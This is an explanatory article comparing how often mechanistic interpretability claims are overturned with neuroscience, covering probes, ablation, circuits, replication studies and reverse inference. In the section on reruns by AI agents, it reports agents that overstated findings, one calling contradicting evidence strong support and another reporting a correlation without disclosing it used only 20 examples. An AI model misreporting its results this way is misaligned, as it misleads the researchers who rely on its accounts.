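# How often mechanistic interpretability claims are overturned, compared with neuroscience

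## What the two fields claim and what overturning a claim means

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and computations, much as neuroscience has tried to explain brains for over a century. Researchers in both fields claim that a particular part has a particular function, and later work sometimes shows that it doesn't. It is hard to say how often this happens in either field. Nobody seems to have counted overturned claims across all of interpretability, though some narrower counts exist. Any count is also hard to interpret without knowing what was claimed and what would overturn it.

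### Looking inside a network

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the running list of numbers at each token's position as a shared channel, called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it.

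The components are of two main kinds. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes how well each position matches the others it can draw on, then copies over a blend of their contents, weighted by the match. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time and transform what is already there. Since every component adds to the stream, its final state is, leaving aside some rescaling, a plain sum:

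final stream = starting list for the token + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The model uses this sum to compute a probability for every possible next token. Because the terms are added together, a researcher can easily remove one head's term and observe how the later computation changes.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property, say whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the network's internal activity. Ablation goes further and interferes. It removes a component's contribution, or puts zero, an average or another input's value in its place. Activation patching copies activity from one run of the network into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one component's activity from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run pushes the answer towards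 Rome, that component carries something that matters to the answer. Ablation and patching share one measure:

effect of a part = score of the normal run − score of the run with the part's activity replaced

where the score might be how strongly the model prefers the right answer.

A circuit is a small set of connected components that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Its faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour it reproduces when researchers replace the activity of everything outside it. If the full model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, the circuit is 75% faithful on that measure. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, leaving 20–40% unexplained.

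Single neurons make awkward units for any of this, since many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Hence the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activity *h* as a combination *Dz*, where *D* is a large dictionary of directions and *z* is a list of mostly zeros saying which few entries are active. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

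The left term penalises poor reconstruction, the right term penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. People or other language models then name each dictionary entry (a "feature") based on the texts that activate it most. The name is a guess about what the feature means, and the training does not guarantee that the guess is correct.

### Looking inside a brain

Neuroscientists have tools closely similar to most of these. In single-cell recording, an electrode beside a neuron picks up its firing while an animal or a patient sees or does something. Researchers used this method to find cells that respond to faces.

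Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but in far less detail. It measures blood oxygen, which changes when neurons become more active. The blood response lags the neural activity by a few seconds, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*. In a typical experiment, as *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* described it in 2004, a person lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and lies still again. Researchers then compare task with rest in each of about 150,000 voxels, which are volumes the size of a grain of rice. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that one voxel can represent about a million brain cells.

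Recording and imaging show what brain activity accompanies a behaviour, but finding out what causes the behaviour requires intervening. Lesion studies examine what a person or an animal can no longer do after damage to a brain area. The primer *Methods matter* gives the classic standard of proof, the double dissociation, in which damage to area A impairs task 1 but spares task 2, while damage to area B does the opposite. Stimulation studies instead drive a region with current and observe the result. Direct stimulation is rare in humans because it needs electrodes inside the skull. The 26 people in *A data resource from concurrent intracranial stimulation and functional MRI* all had severe epilepsy and already had electrodes implanted for their treatment.

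### Four claims about one attention head

Take an invented case. A model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and a researcher suspects one attention head.

She begins with a probe that classifies subjects as singular or plural from the head's output with 95% accuracy. This supports the weakest claim, that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

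She ablates the head, and the probability of "are" drops from 0.9 to 0.5. She can now claim that the head affects the output, but she still doesn't know why. The head may pass on the subject's number, or it may pass on general context that later layers need for almost any prediction, in which case ablating it would affect much more than the verb.

The claim "this head carries the subject's number to the verb" names the head's role and makes a sharper prediction. If a researcher copies the head's activity from "The key to the cabinets" into the run on "The keys to the cabinet", the model should switch from "are" to "is". The same copied activity should also change "were" to "was" in a past-tense sentence. If it only makes "is" more likely, the head carries that particular word rather than the subject's number.

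The strongest claim is that she has found the algorithm, in which the model locates the subject, copies its number and picks the verb to match. To support this claim, she has to account for other procedures that give the same answers. A model that copied the number of the *first noun* would also get "The keys to the cabinet" right, and would fail only on something like "Near the cabinets the key". Identifiability is the question of whether the available evidence can single out one explanation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability papers often describe evidence of correlation, or of an intervention's effect, in language that implies a stronger claim.

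*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines a real case of the gap between an effect and a role. The case comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, answering questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five selected heads cut the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which makes the answer about six and a half times less likely. Restoring the leading head's normal activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Information about the task was also readable at the selected heads. On that evidence, many people would have called the leading head an addition head, or something close to it.

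Then Quirke moved the head's activity from an addition question into a subtraction question. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but in the control, activity from a question that asked for the same operation as the target raised it even more, by 1.338. The patch was moving broad context about the prompt and little that was specific to addition. Quirke ran the full test on only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, and acknowledges that other components may hold a portable "add" signal. For this head, though, the result overturns only the role claim and leaves the presence and effect claims in place.

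Neuroscience has the same steps. Finding cells that fire in response to faces shows that information about faces is present. Lesions, drugs and stimulation have shown that such cells play a causal part in seeing faces, but as Hu and colleagues note, this doesn't establish what the cells compute. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) finds that many studies in both fields treat locating a causal part as if it were explaining a mechanism. Researchers knew where in the brain speech is processed long before anyone had a good account of what each area contributes.

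The kinds of claims a field makes affect any comparison of revision rates. A field that claims to have identified algorithms will have to take claims back much more often than one that claims only that something is present, even if their experiments are equally careful.

### Four things that can happen to a claim

A claim is *overturned* when later work shows that its central content is false or an artefact of the method. Barez and colleagues give the example of tools that compare a model before and after further training. With one common training penalty, these tools can report features as new to the retrained model when they are not.

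A claim is *reinterpreted* when the data stand but researchers replace their account of what the part does. For example, face cells still fire in response to faces. Neuroscientists once proposed that the brain represents an object through cells like these, but later attributed the representation to the pattern of activity across many cells.

A *narrowed* claim holds for fewer inputs, models or abilities than first stated. For example, Joshi and colleagues mention circuits that work on the test prompts but are brittle on a different mix of text.

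Some claims *hold*, which should mean that someone tried to refute them and failed. Many other claims are still accepted only because no one has retested them. One claim that holds is that, in small transformers with two layers and no MLPs, a pair of attention heads continues repeated sequences. One head marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Ablations and an analysis of how the two heads connect both support this account.

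These outcomes all differ somewhat from a failed replication. A replication fails when someone repeats the procedure and the effect does not appear, which casts doubt on the data. The original result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or the second laboratory may have done something differently. When an interpretation changes, the effect still appears, but researchers no longer accept the earlier explanation of it. Anyone who runs Quirke's code on the same model should get the same numbers, but that would not be evidence that the "addition head" is real, since the same method will produce the same artefact again.

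Replication rates, the natural measure in neuroscience, will therefore miss much of what goes wrong in interpretability. Rerunning a fixed network on fixed inputs nearly always gives the same result. Problems tend to appear later, when researchers try another model or new prompts, or propose a rival explanation.

### How fair the comparison is

Vilas and colleagues point out that mechanistic interpretability and neuroscience share goals, concepts and methods, and differ mainly in what they study. Interpretability researchers openly borrow tools from neuroscience, and *Trading places*, in The Transmitter, notes that they often reinvent others.

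Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists ways in which researchers have better access to artificial networks than neuroscientists have to brains. They can record every neuron in a network, without noise, on millions of inputs, and return to the same neurons a year later. They can also read the strength of every connection. Researchers in different places can study an identical network, down to a particular neuron that they agree detects cars. A neuroscientist records from only a few cells in an animal and can't return to them after it dies.

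Brain mapping has advanced considerably since he wrote. In September 2026 a team published a wiring map of the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* presents as the first complete one for an adult male animal. The human brain has more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, as Gawrylewski writes in *The brain, solved*. A wiring map also does not by itself give the strength of each connection, which can be read directly in an artificial neural network.

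Networks are also easier to lesion cleanly than brains. An ablation causes no swelling or scarring, and the researcher can undo it at once, although later components sometimes compensate for the missing one within the same run. Researchers have nothing like that control over the damage in a stroke patient. Perhaps the most useful advantage is a test that no one can run on a brain. A researcher can randomise a network's weights, repeat the analysis and check whether the method reports structure where training put none.

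There is some reason to doubt that such access would settle most disputes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip, a system that engineers understand completely and on which any experiment was possible. According to a later review, *A dynamical perspective*, the methods gave no satisfying explanation of how the chip worked. The Transmitter also cites mathematical results that fully understanding a circuit can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten neurons have about a thousand possible subsets to silence, and fifty have about a quadrillion.

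Then there is age. The papers that gave mechanistic interpretability its present shape date from about 2020, and the best-known work on language models from 2022 onwards. The move from face cells to population codes took decades. A young field has had less time to find its mistakes, and a little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *w* be the share of claims that are wrong and *p* the chance that someone exposes a given wrong claim in any one year. After *t* years the share exposed is

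w × (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)

Suppose *p*, the yearly chance that a wrong claim is overturned, is 5% in both fields, and 11% of claims in each have been overturned so far. If the claims in one field are five years old on average, about half of them must be wrong. If those in the other are fifty years old, only about 12% are wrong. The first field would then have about four times the share of wrong claims, even though the same share had been overturned in both.

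But *p* probably differs between the two fields, because checking a claim about a public network may take an afternoon, while checking one about monkeys may take years. If we raise *p* to 30% for the networks, the same 11% implies that roughly 13% of the claims about them are wrong, which nearly closes the gap. These numbers are made up, and the real value of *p* is unknown in both fields. It also depends on whether people bother to check, and few people may still study a network that was popular three years ago.

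## Measured rates of replication and overclaiming

No one has measured how often claims are overturned in either field as a whole. Most narrower counts measure something related, such as the number of people scanned in a study or how boldly a paper states its results.

### Counts from neuroscience

Probably the best-known figure is for statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In *Power failure*, Button, Ioannidis and colleagues (2013) analysed 49 meta-analyses covering 730 neuroscience studies. They treated each pooled effect as the true one and calculated each study's chance of detecting it. Median power was 21%. For 461 imaging studies of differences in brain volume, it was 8%.

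Low power makes real effects easy to miss and positive results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 possible effects, of which 20 are real, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each of the other 80. They will get about 4 false alarms. With 80% power they also detect 16 real effects, so a fifth of their positive findings are wrong. With 21% power they detect only about 4 real effects, so half of their positive findings are wrong. The 20 in 100 is hypothetical, and Button's team had no way to measure the real proportion. Power also varies widely around the median. Nord and colleagues reanalysed the same 730 studies in 2017 and found some groups with very low power and others with high power.

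In *A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations*, Boekel, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2015) retested 17 reported correlations from five studies, including one between grey matter and a person's number of Facebook friends. They fixed their analysis before collecting data. For 16 of the 17, the evidence leaned towards no correlation, but often only slightly, and the sample of 36 people was small. A study of that size has roughly an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

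In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) examined how large such studies need to be. They drew smaller samples from scans of about 50,000 people to see what a typical study would have found. The median study in the field had about 25 participants. At that size, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, while the largest correlation that replicated in the full data was 0.16. Two laboratories could easily report opposite results by chance. This problem affects studies of differences between people, such as whether those with thicker cortex score higher on a test. It applies much less to experiments that compare each person's brain during a task and at rest, and almost not at all to lesion studies.

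The newest effort of this kind, EEGManyLabs, began in 2021 and repeats famous experiments in many laboratories at once. Its organisers identified 27 influential studies that used electrodes on the scalp, and planned to replicate 20 of them in at least three laboratories each. In 2025, Constant, Mandal and colleagues published one of these replications, which concerned a small voltage difference between the two sides of the head that researchers use as a marker of attention. The team had 779 recordings from 22 laboratories. The signal appeared clearly when people looked for shapes, but the planned test failed for colours, and the team pointed to the difficulty of choosing the time window for analysis in advance. This result is hard to classify as either an overturned claim or a plain success.

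These numbers describe sample sizes, particular effects and, in a project where 70 teams analysed one fMRI dataset, disagreement between analysts. They don't measure how often theories are overturned. A theory of attention, for example, can still be right if one effect fails to replicate, and can be wrong even if every effect replicates.

### How strongly interpretability papers word their claims

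In interpretability the largest count is about language. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and asked whether the wording went further than the method allowed. They placed each method on a ladder with three rungs. Observation, such as training a probe, is at the bottom, and intervention, such as ablation or patching, is in the middle. The top rung is for evidence about what would have happened in a particular case, or that a mechanism is necessary or unique. They placed the wording of each claim on the same ladder and computed

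gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

If researchers patch a head and write that it "mediates" a behaviour, the gap is 0, but if they write that it "performs" the task, the gap is 1. If they only train a probe and write that the model "encodes" a property, the gap is 2.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had a gap, with a statistical uncertainty of about 44% to 63%. Most gaps were a single rung, but 12.4% of claims had a gap of two. The average rate was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied work. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and in the rest of the paper, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to explain the gaps. Twelve of the 99 gaps rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit" for a circuit the researchers had found. Excluding those twelve lowers the overall rate to 47%.

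Language models coded the claims, with some human checks. Claude Opus 4.5 made the first pass, and seven models then classified every claim independently. Their agreement on wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the team had set beforehand. The share of claims in which a model found a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt.

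The number of gaps found depends heavily on how a few verbs are coded. The codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the same paper's checklist for practitioners lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which is the bottom rung. Coding the papers by the checklist would produce fewer gaps.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy, and one of their cases supports the warning. Several groups had independently replicated the findings of a paper that described its work as fully reverse-engineering an algorithm, even though its claims had gaps of one or two rungs. The annotators also searched for replications of each claim and coded them as successful, partial or failed. Those codes could have given the field its first replication rate, but the published analysis reports no totals for them, and its script has the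 replication tables commented out.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for a different kind of overclaiming, in which papers make causal claims without stating the conditions those claims depend on. For example, patching a head identifies a cause only if it doesn't activate a parallel pathway that was idle in the normal run. They found no section on such conditions in ten hand-picked papers, though six discussed them in part. Five of the ten supported a causal claim with a score such as faithfulness without saying what else had to be true. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the conditions, and both were critiques of existing methods.

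Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal a section in the body of a paper, so this second result adds little evidence. The coders also judged whether each abstract used a validation score in place of a causal argument. They counted 19 papers that did if each disagreement was settled in favor of the more lenient coder, and 26 if it was settled in favor of the harsher one. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier warnings about misleading patches had made researchers in that area more careful. They don't offer any of these numbers as estimates for the whole field.

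### Reruns by AI agents

Checking a paper's results, unlike its wording, requires rerunning experiments, which AI agents have made much easier. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe MechEvalAgent, an agent that reads a project's paper and code, repeats the experiments and tests whether the findings hold for new models and inputs. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, and more than 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility.

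Only ten of the 30 projects were published work by people, so this figure is not a failure rate for published research. AI agents wrote the other 20, of which ten tried to reproduce known results and ten explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

The test was also very strict. It had about ten reproducibility checks, and a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. One check was for redundant code, on which the agent and human reviewers agreed only 30–40% of the time. The human repositories passed 78.9% of all checks on average. If every project had a 79% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, about nine in ten projects would fail at least one (1 − 0.79¹⁰).

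The human repositories often had mundane problems. One project on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for its probe analysis and for its tests against attacks. Another, on how models track what characters believe, had a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. These problems stop others from checking a finding, but they are not evidence that it is false.

Some of the AI-written projects had worse problems. One agent was reproducing a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The agent concluded that its evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, although its version of the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong name. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had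 used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. None of the 20 AI-written projects passed the check for error bars or significance tests, while six of the ten human ones did. These are failures of the agents, not evidence against the original GPT-2 circuit.

In machine learning more broadly, *RECLAIM* (2026) gives an idea of how often replications fail because of the agent. The best agent it tested reproduced 41% of papers with released code, data and trained weights, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when it had no code. The RECLAIM team had verified that the materials for the first group were available, so most failures in that group must be due to the agent, and a stronger one would presumably reproduce more of the same papers.

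*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. Its system received the central claim of each of 16 interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and had to design its own test. Human experts gave its work average scores between 83% and 92% for use of data, design, execution and analysis. The scores rate the quality of the work, so an attempt that contradicted the original paper could still score well on analysis if it explained the difference plausibly. On the same 16 claims, Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower, and a system called AI Scientist scored 31 to 38 points lower, mainly because it struggled with problems such as missing software and unusual file layouts. Since all three systems tested the same claims, the gaps between them don't reflect differences in whether the claims were true, and the scores aren't a replication rate. They also don't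 measure the effect of different analysis choices, which flipped circuit-level results at a rate of 0.73 in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026).

Even a careful replication may not clearly confirm or overturn a claim. Earlier work had reported that a language model writing a rhyming couplet chooses the rhyme in advance and holds it at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the key intervention on small open models and obtained a curve of the same shape, but no probe could find the planned word at the line break. Larger models may still have the mechanism. The replicators also had to reconstruct the settings because the original study had not reported how strong its interventions were. Joshi and colleagues' coding scheme would presumably class this as a partial replication, a category too broad to show that the effect was reproduced without support for its proposed explanation.

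### Why matching the published answer proves little

All of these reruns use the published result as the standard. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, argue that matching it is a poor test of whether an explanation is true. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that investigates each component of a known circuit, then compared its explanations with those of human researchers for six published circuits. The agent did fairly well, but they found several reasons not to rely on that match.

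The published answer may itself be doubtful. Researchers had labelled one attention head in a Pythia-160M circuit a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the token just before. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that rejected the label would lose marks, even though it might be right. However, the label was based on a much narrower set of sentences and might still be fair for those.

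An agent can also match the published answer without discovering it. When asked directly, Claude could list the heads of the GPT-2 circuit and their roles from memory, although it gave no sign during the analysis that it recognised the task. For another circuit, it guessed something close to the published algorithm from the task alone. Because so few circuits are well studied, a plausible guess is often enough to match the published answer.

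Haklay and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning by mixing randomly shuffled results into the experimental results the agent received and gradually increasing the shuffled share. The agent's accuracy barely changed at first, then dropped sharply once the share passed 70%. The agent evidently used the experiments to some degree, since its accuracy would not have dropped if it had relied on memory alone. But its stable accuracy below 70% could mean either that it remembered the answer or that it could still detect the pattern despite the shuffled results.

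They also tried a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored how well the similarities measured this way fit a proposed grouping, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, the human researchers' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. So the published groupings capture some real similarity between heads, though in some cases not much. The test doesn't show whether the researchers named the shared job correctly.

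### Why a list of reversals has no denominator

There is no measured rate, and famous claims that later failed are a poor substitute for one because researchers don't choose at random what to retest. Lin and Liu, Bai and colleagues, and Haklay and colleagues all included the GPT-2 circuit above in their samples. The last two groups also included two other GPT-2 circuits, one for comparing years and one for completing acronyms. Most published circuits have probably never received as much scrutiny.

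In a hypothetical field of 1,000 claims, 50 are famous and 950 are obscure. In each group, 20% of the claims are wrong, and retests are always accurate. Other researchers retest 40 of the famous claims and overturn 8, but retest only 19 of the obscure ones and overturn about 4. Famous claims then make up about two thirds of the reversals, although they are only 5% of the field and no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

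The failure rate calculated for this field depends on what the 12 reversals are divided by. Dividing by all 1,000 claims gives 1.2%, which is far too low because nearly all the claims are untested. Dividing by the 59 retests gives the correct rate, about 20%, but requires a record of every retest, including the 47 that confirmed the original claim. Many confirmations go unpublished because they are dull. If researchers publish all 12 reversals but only 12 of the 47 confirmations, a reader of the literature will conclude that half the field is wrong.

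Even the 20% depends on famous and obscure claims being equally reliable. Famous claims may be less reliable, because surprising results attract attention, or more reliable, because they come from more careful groups. People also tend to retest claims they already doubt. A complete record of retests can't correct for that, since it omits the claims that nobody doubted enough to retest.

A reliable estimate of how often claims are overturned would require retesting every claim in a random sample, drawn before anyone knew which claims had held up. EEGManyLabs runs retests but selected its experiments for their influence, so even complete results would give a rate only for influential EEG experiments. Joshi and colleagues cover more ordinary work, but their selection wasn't random either, and they searched for existing replications rather than running new ones.

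## Inferring a function from activity

*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes an experiment in which people in a scanner could punish a partner who had cheated them in an economic game. When they did, the dorsal striatum, an area deep in the brain, became active. Earlier studies had linked the striatum to reward, so the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. Inferring a mental process from brain activity in this way is called reverse inference. Poldrack wrote that nearly every imaging paper, his own included, used it to explain unpredicted activity.

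The logic isn't valid as a deduction. Reward may activate the striatum every time, but if other things activate it too, an active striatum doesn't prove reward. It can still be evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its strength:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) ÷ P(activity)

It is easier to see what matters if we use odds, meaning the chance that the process is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

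odds after seeing the activity = Bayes factor × odds before

Bayes factor = P(activity | process) ÷ P(activity | no process)

If a region is active in almost every task, the Bayes factor is close to 1, and the region's activity provides almost no evidence about the process.

### Broca's area and language

Poldrack tried this on a familiar pairing, Broca's area and language. He counted how many of the 3,222 experimental comparisons then in the BrainMap database, which came from 749 papers, reported activity inside a 20 mm cube in the left frontal lobe.

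| | Active in the cube | Not active |
|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5%). The ratio of these rates gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If a comparison was initially 50% likely to involve language, activity in the cube would raise that probability to 69%. By the convention Poldrack cites, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

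Even odds are also a generous starting point. People mostly use reverse inference for processes that the experiment did not set out to manipulate, so the starting probability should be lower. If it is 10%, the same activity raises it only to 20%. Finding the cube inactive changes the probability little, lowering even odds to 47%, because the cube was also inactive in most of the language comparisons.

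Activity in a more selective region would be stronger evidence. When Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 mm, the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, enough to raise a 50% probability to 82%. At 40 mm, the factor fell to 1.7, which would raise it to 63%. Researchers often equate Broca's area with a standard anatomical region about as large as a 28 mm cube, so many inferences about it were probably weaker than the original cube's Bayes factor suggests. If the original cube had been active in only 1% of the other comparisons, the factor would have been 19, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 95%, or from 10% to 68%.

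These figures depend on the database's labels, which Poldrack thought were too coarse. Some comparisons with other labels may well have involved language, for example if people silently named the pictures they saw. That would make the region look less selective than it is.

Researchers can also raise the starting probability with evidence from behaviour. Poldrack's example was Greene and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas. Dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others activated areas then associated with emotion, and people who approved of acting took longer to answer, as if overcoming a feeling. Poldrack thought the two results together made a better case than the scans alone. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) object that the scans distinguished kinds of dilemma, not kinds of answer, so they can't show that people who approve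 and people who refuse reason differently.

### Does the anterior cingulate signal pain?

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds to pain, mistakes, effort, conflicting instructions and much else. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) tried to find the best single description of its function using Neurosynth. This automated database of more than 10,000 fMRI studies categorizes each study by the words its paper uses often.

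They accepted that many tasks activate the region. But when they tried to infer the mental process from activity at eight locations along it, the activity was reliable evidence of pain at seven, of conflict at one, and of executive control or salience at none. They suspected that mislabeled anatomy caused some of the old confusion, because many papers that claim activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate report a location just above it, in a motor area.

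Yarkoni (2015), in *Still not selective*, objected that Lieberman and Eisenberger had misread the output of Neurosynth, his own database. Their comparison used Z-scores, which measure how sure we can be that an association isn't zero. A Z-score grows with the number of studies even if the association stays the same. Suppose a region is active in 20% of studies on some topic and 10% of 10,000 other studies, for a Bayes factor of 2. With 400 studies on the topic, Z is about 6.4. With 100 it is about 3.3, although activity is just as informative. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had only wanted to know whether the accumulated evidence supported a reverse inference, not to compare effect sizes. That is a fair defence of the claim that activity in the region they studied is associated with pain, but it doesn't help much with the claim that the region is selective for pain, which is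 about relative effect size.

Ten researchers, including Wager, Atlas, Poldrack and Yarkoni, then published *Pain in the ACC?*, a short reply. They read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity near one of the seven "pain" points. Only 12% were about pain, while half were about cognition. They added that single-cell recordings had linked only a small minority of neurons there to pain. A 2018 review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, agreed and called the region's response largely unselective.

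The 12% is low partly because researchers seldom study pain. In Lieberman and Eisenberger's database, 410 of the 10,903 papers, just under 4%, were marked by the word "pain". Going from that share to 12% multiplies the odds by about 3.5, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to 78%. This calculation is rough, because pain studies were identified differently for the two percentages. Still, it suggests that activity here is somewhat better evidence of pain than activity in Poldrack's cube was of language, though it remains a poor sign of pain in a study picked at random. Much of the disagreement was about the starting probability. Lieberman and Eisenberger assumed 50% for every topic, while Wager and colleagues used the mix of topics in the literature. Neither is right for a particular experiment, where the starting probability depends on what participants were doing in the scanner.

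*Generalizable representations of pain, cognitive control, and negative emotion in medial frontal cortex* (Kragel, Kano and colleagues, including Wager, 2018) pooled scans of 270 people from 18 studies covering all three. In the anterior midcingulate, a name for much the same region, the pattern of activity across voxels was more alike between people feeling different types of pain (average correlation 0.13) than between people in pain and people doing a cognitive control task or feeling a negative emotion (about 0.01). The correlations are small, but they hold across heat, pressure and pain in the internal organs, and they are hard to explain if the region registers only that something is important.

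The claim that activity in the region as a whole signals pain has been overturned, but the narrower claim that the region contains a pattern specific to pain has held so far. Researchers are also still looking for one function that explains all of the region's responses. *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex* (Yao, Liu and colleagues) tested whether that function is choosing how to respond to harm or error, by scanning 23 people during threat, a mental conflict task and painful heat.

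Lieberman and Eisenberger had made a similar claim for the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deeper in the brain. Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes*, tested it on scans of 540 people and checked the resulting map on another 608. They found zones that respond preferentially to pain, but the upper part of the anterior insula responded to all four kinds of task they examined, including cognitive control and pleasant stimuli. This narrows the claim to certain zones, and even there a single voxel probably contains neurons that respond preferentially to different things.

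### When researchers measure selectivity

The formula for reverse inference still works if someone has measured how a region behaves across many tasks. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) argued that large shared databases could provide these measurements, which informal reviews of the literature could not.

The strongest evidence for that view comes from decoding, in which a classifier predicts the mental process from the whole pattern of activity. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, assembled 30 studies with 837 people and 196 experimental conditions. They labelled each condition with every term that applied to it, such as faces, digits or right hand, and trained a decoder to predict which terms were present. They tested it on whole studies, held out three at a time. The decoder could recognise the terms in tasks it had never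 seen, which it could not have done if it had only learned the quirks of one laboratory's experiment. A later project described in CEA's *FUNCTIONAL MRI AND NEUROCOGNITIVE MAPPING* decoded more than 50 classes of mental process after training on tens of thousands of images.

Most of the 2018 terms, however, describe what a person saw, heard or did with their hands, which an experimenter can verify. The disputed inferences concern processes like reward, conflict and emotion. Somebody first has to decide which experiments contain these processes, and a decoder trained on bad labels will learn to predict them. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, urges similar caution about treating decoding as the answer to reverse inference. Even an accurate decoder shows only that a pattern accompanies a process, and the brain may not use the differences the decoder detected.

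### Readable but unused

Probes invite the same inference about neural networks. If one can read the tense of a sentence, it is tempting to infer that the network uses tense. The Bayes factor here would be

P(probe succeeds | network uses the property) ÷ P(probe succeeds | network does not use it)

But the denominator of this fraction can be large. Suppose probes succeed for 95% of the properties a network uses and 80% of those it ignores. A successful probe would then raise the probability that the network uses a property from 50% to only 54%. The 80% is invented, but several experiments show that we shouldn't assume the real rate is small.

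One way to get a misleading success is for the probe to do the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. Nothing in the network's training could have prepared it for those labels, so a probe that does well must be memorising them. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

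A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. This differs from the selectivity of a brain region, although it serves a similar purpose. Some popular probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018, did nearly as well on random labels as on real ones. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but considerably more selective on its second, so where the information appears to be located depends on the measure. Researchers have since made related checks on networks with random weights.

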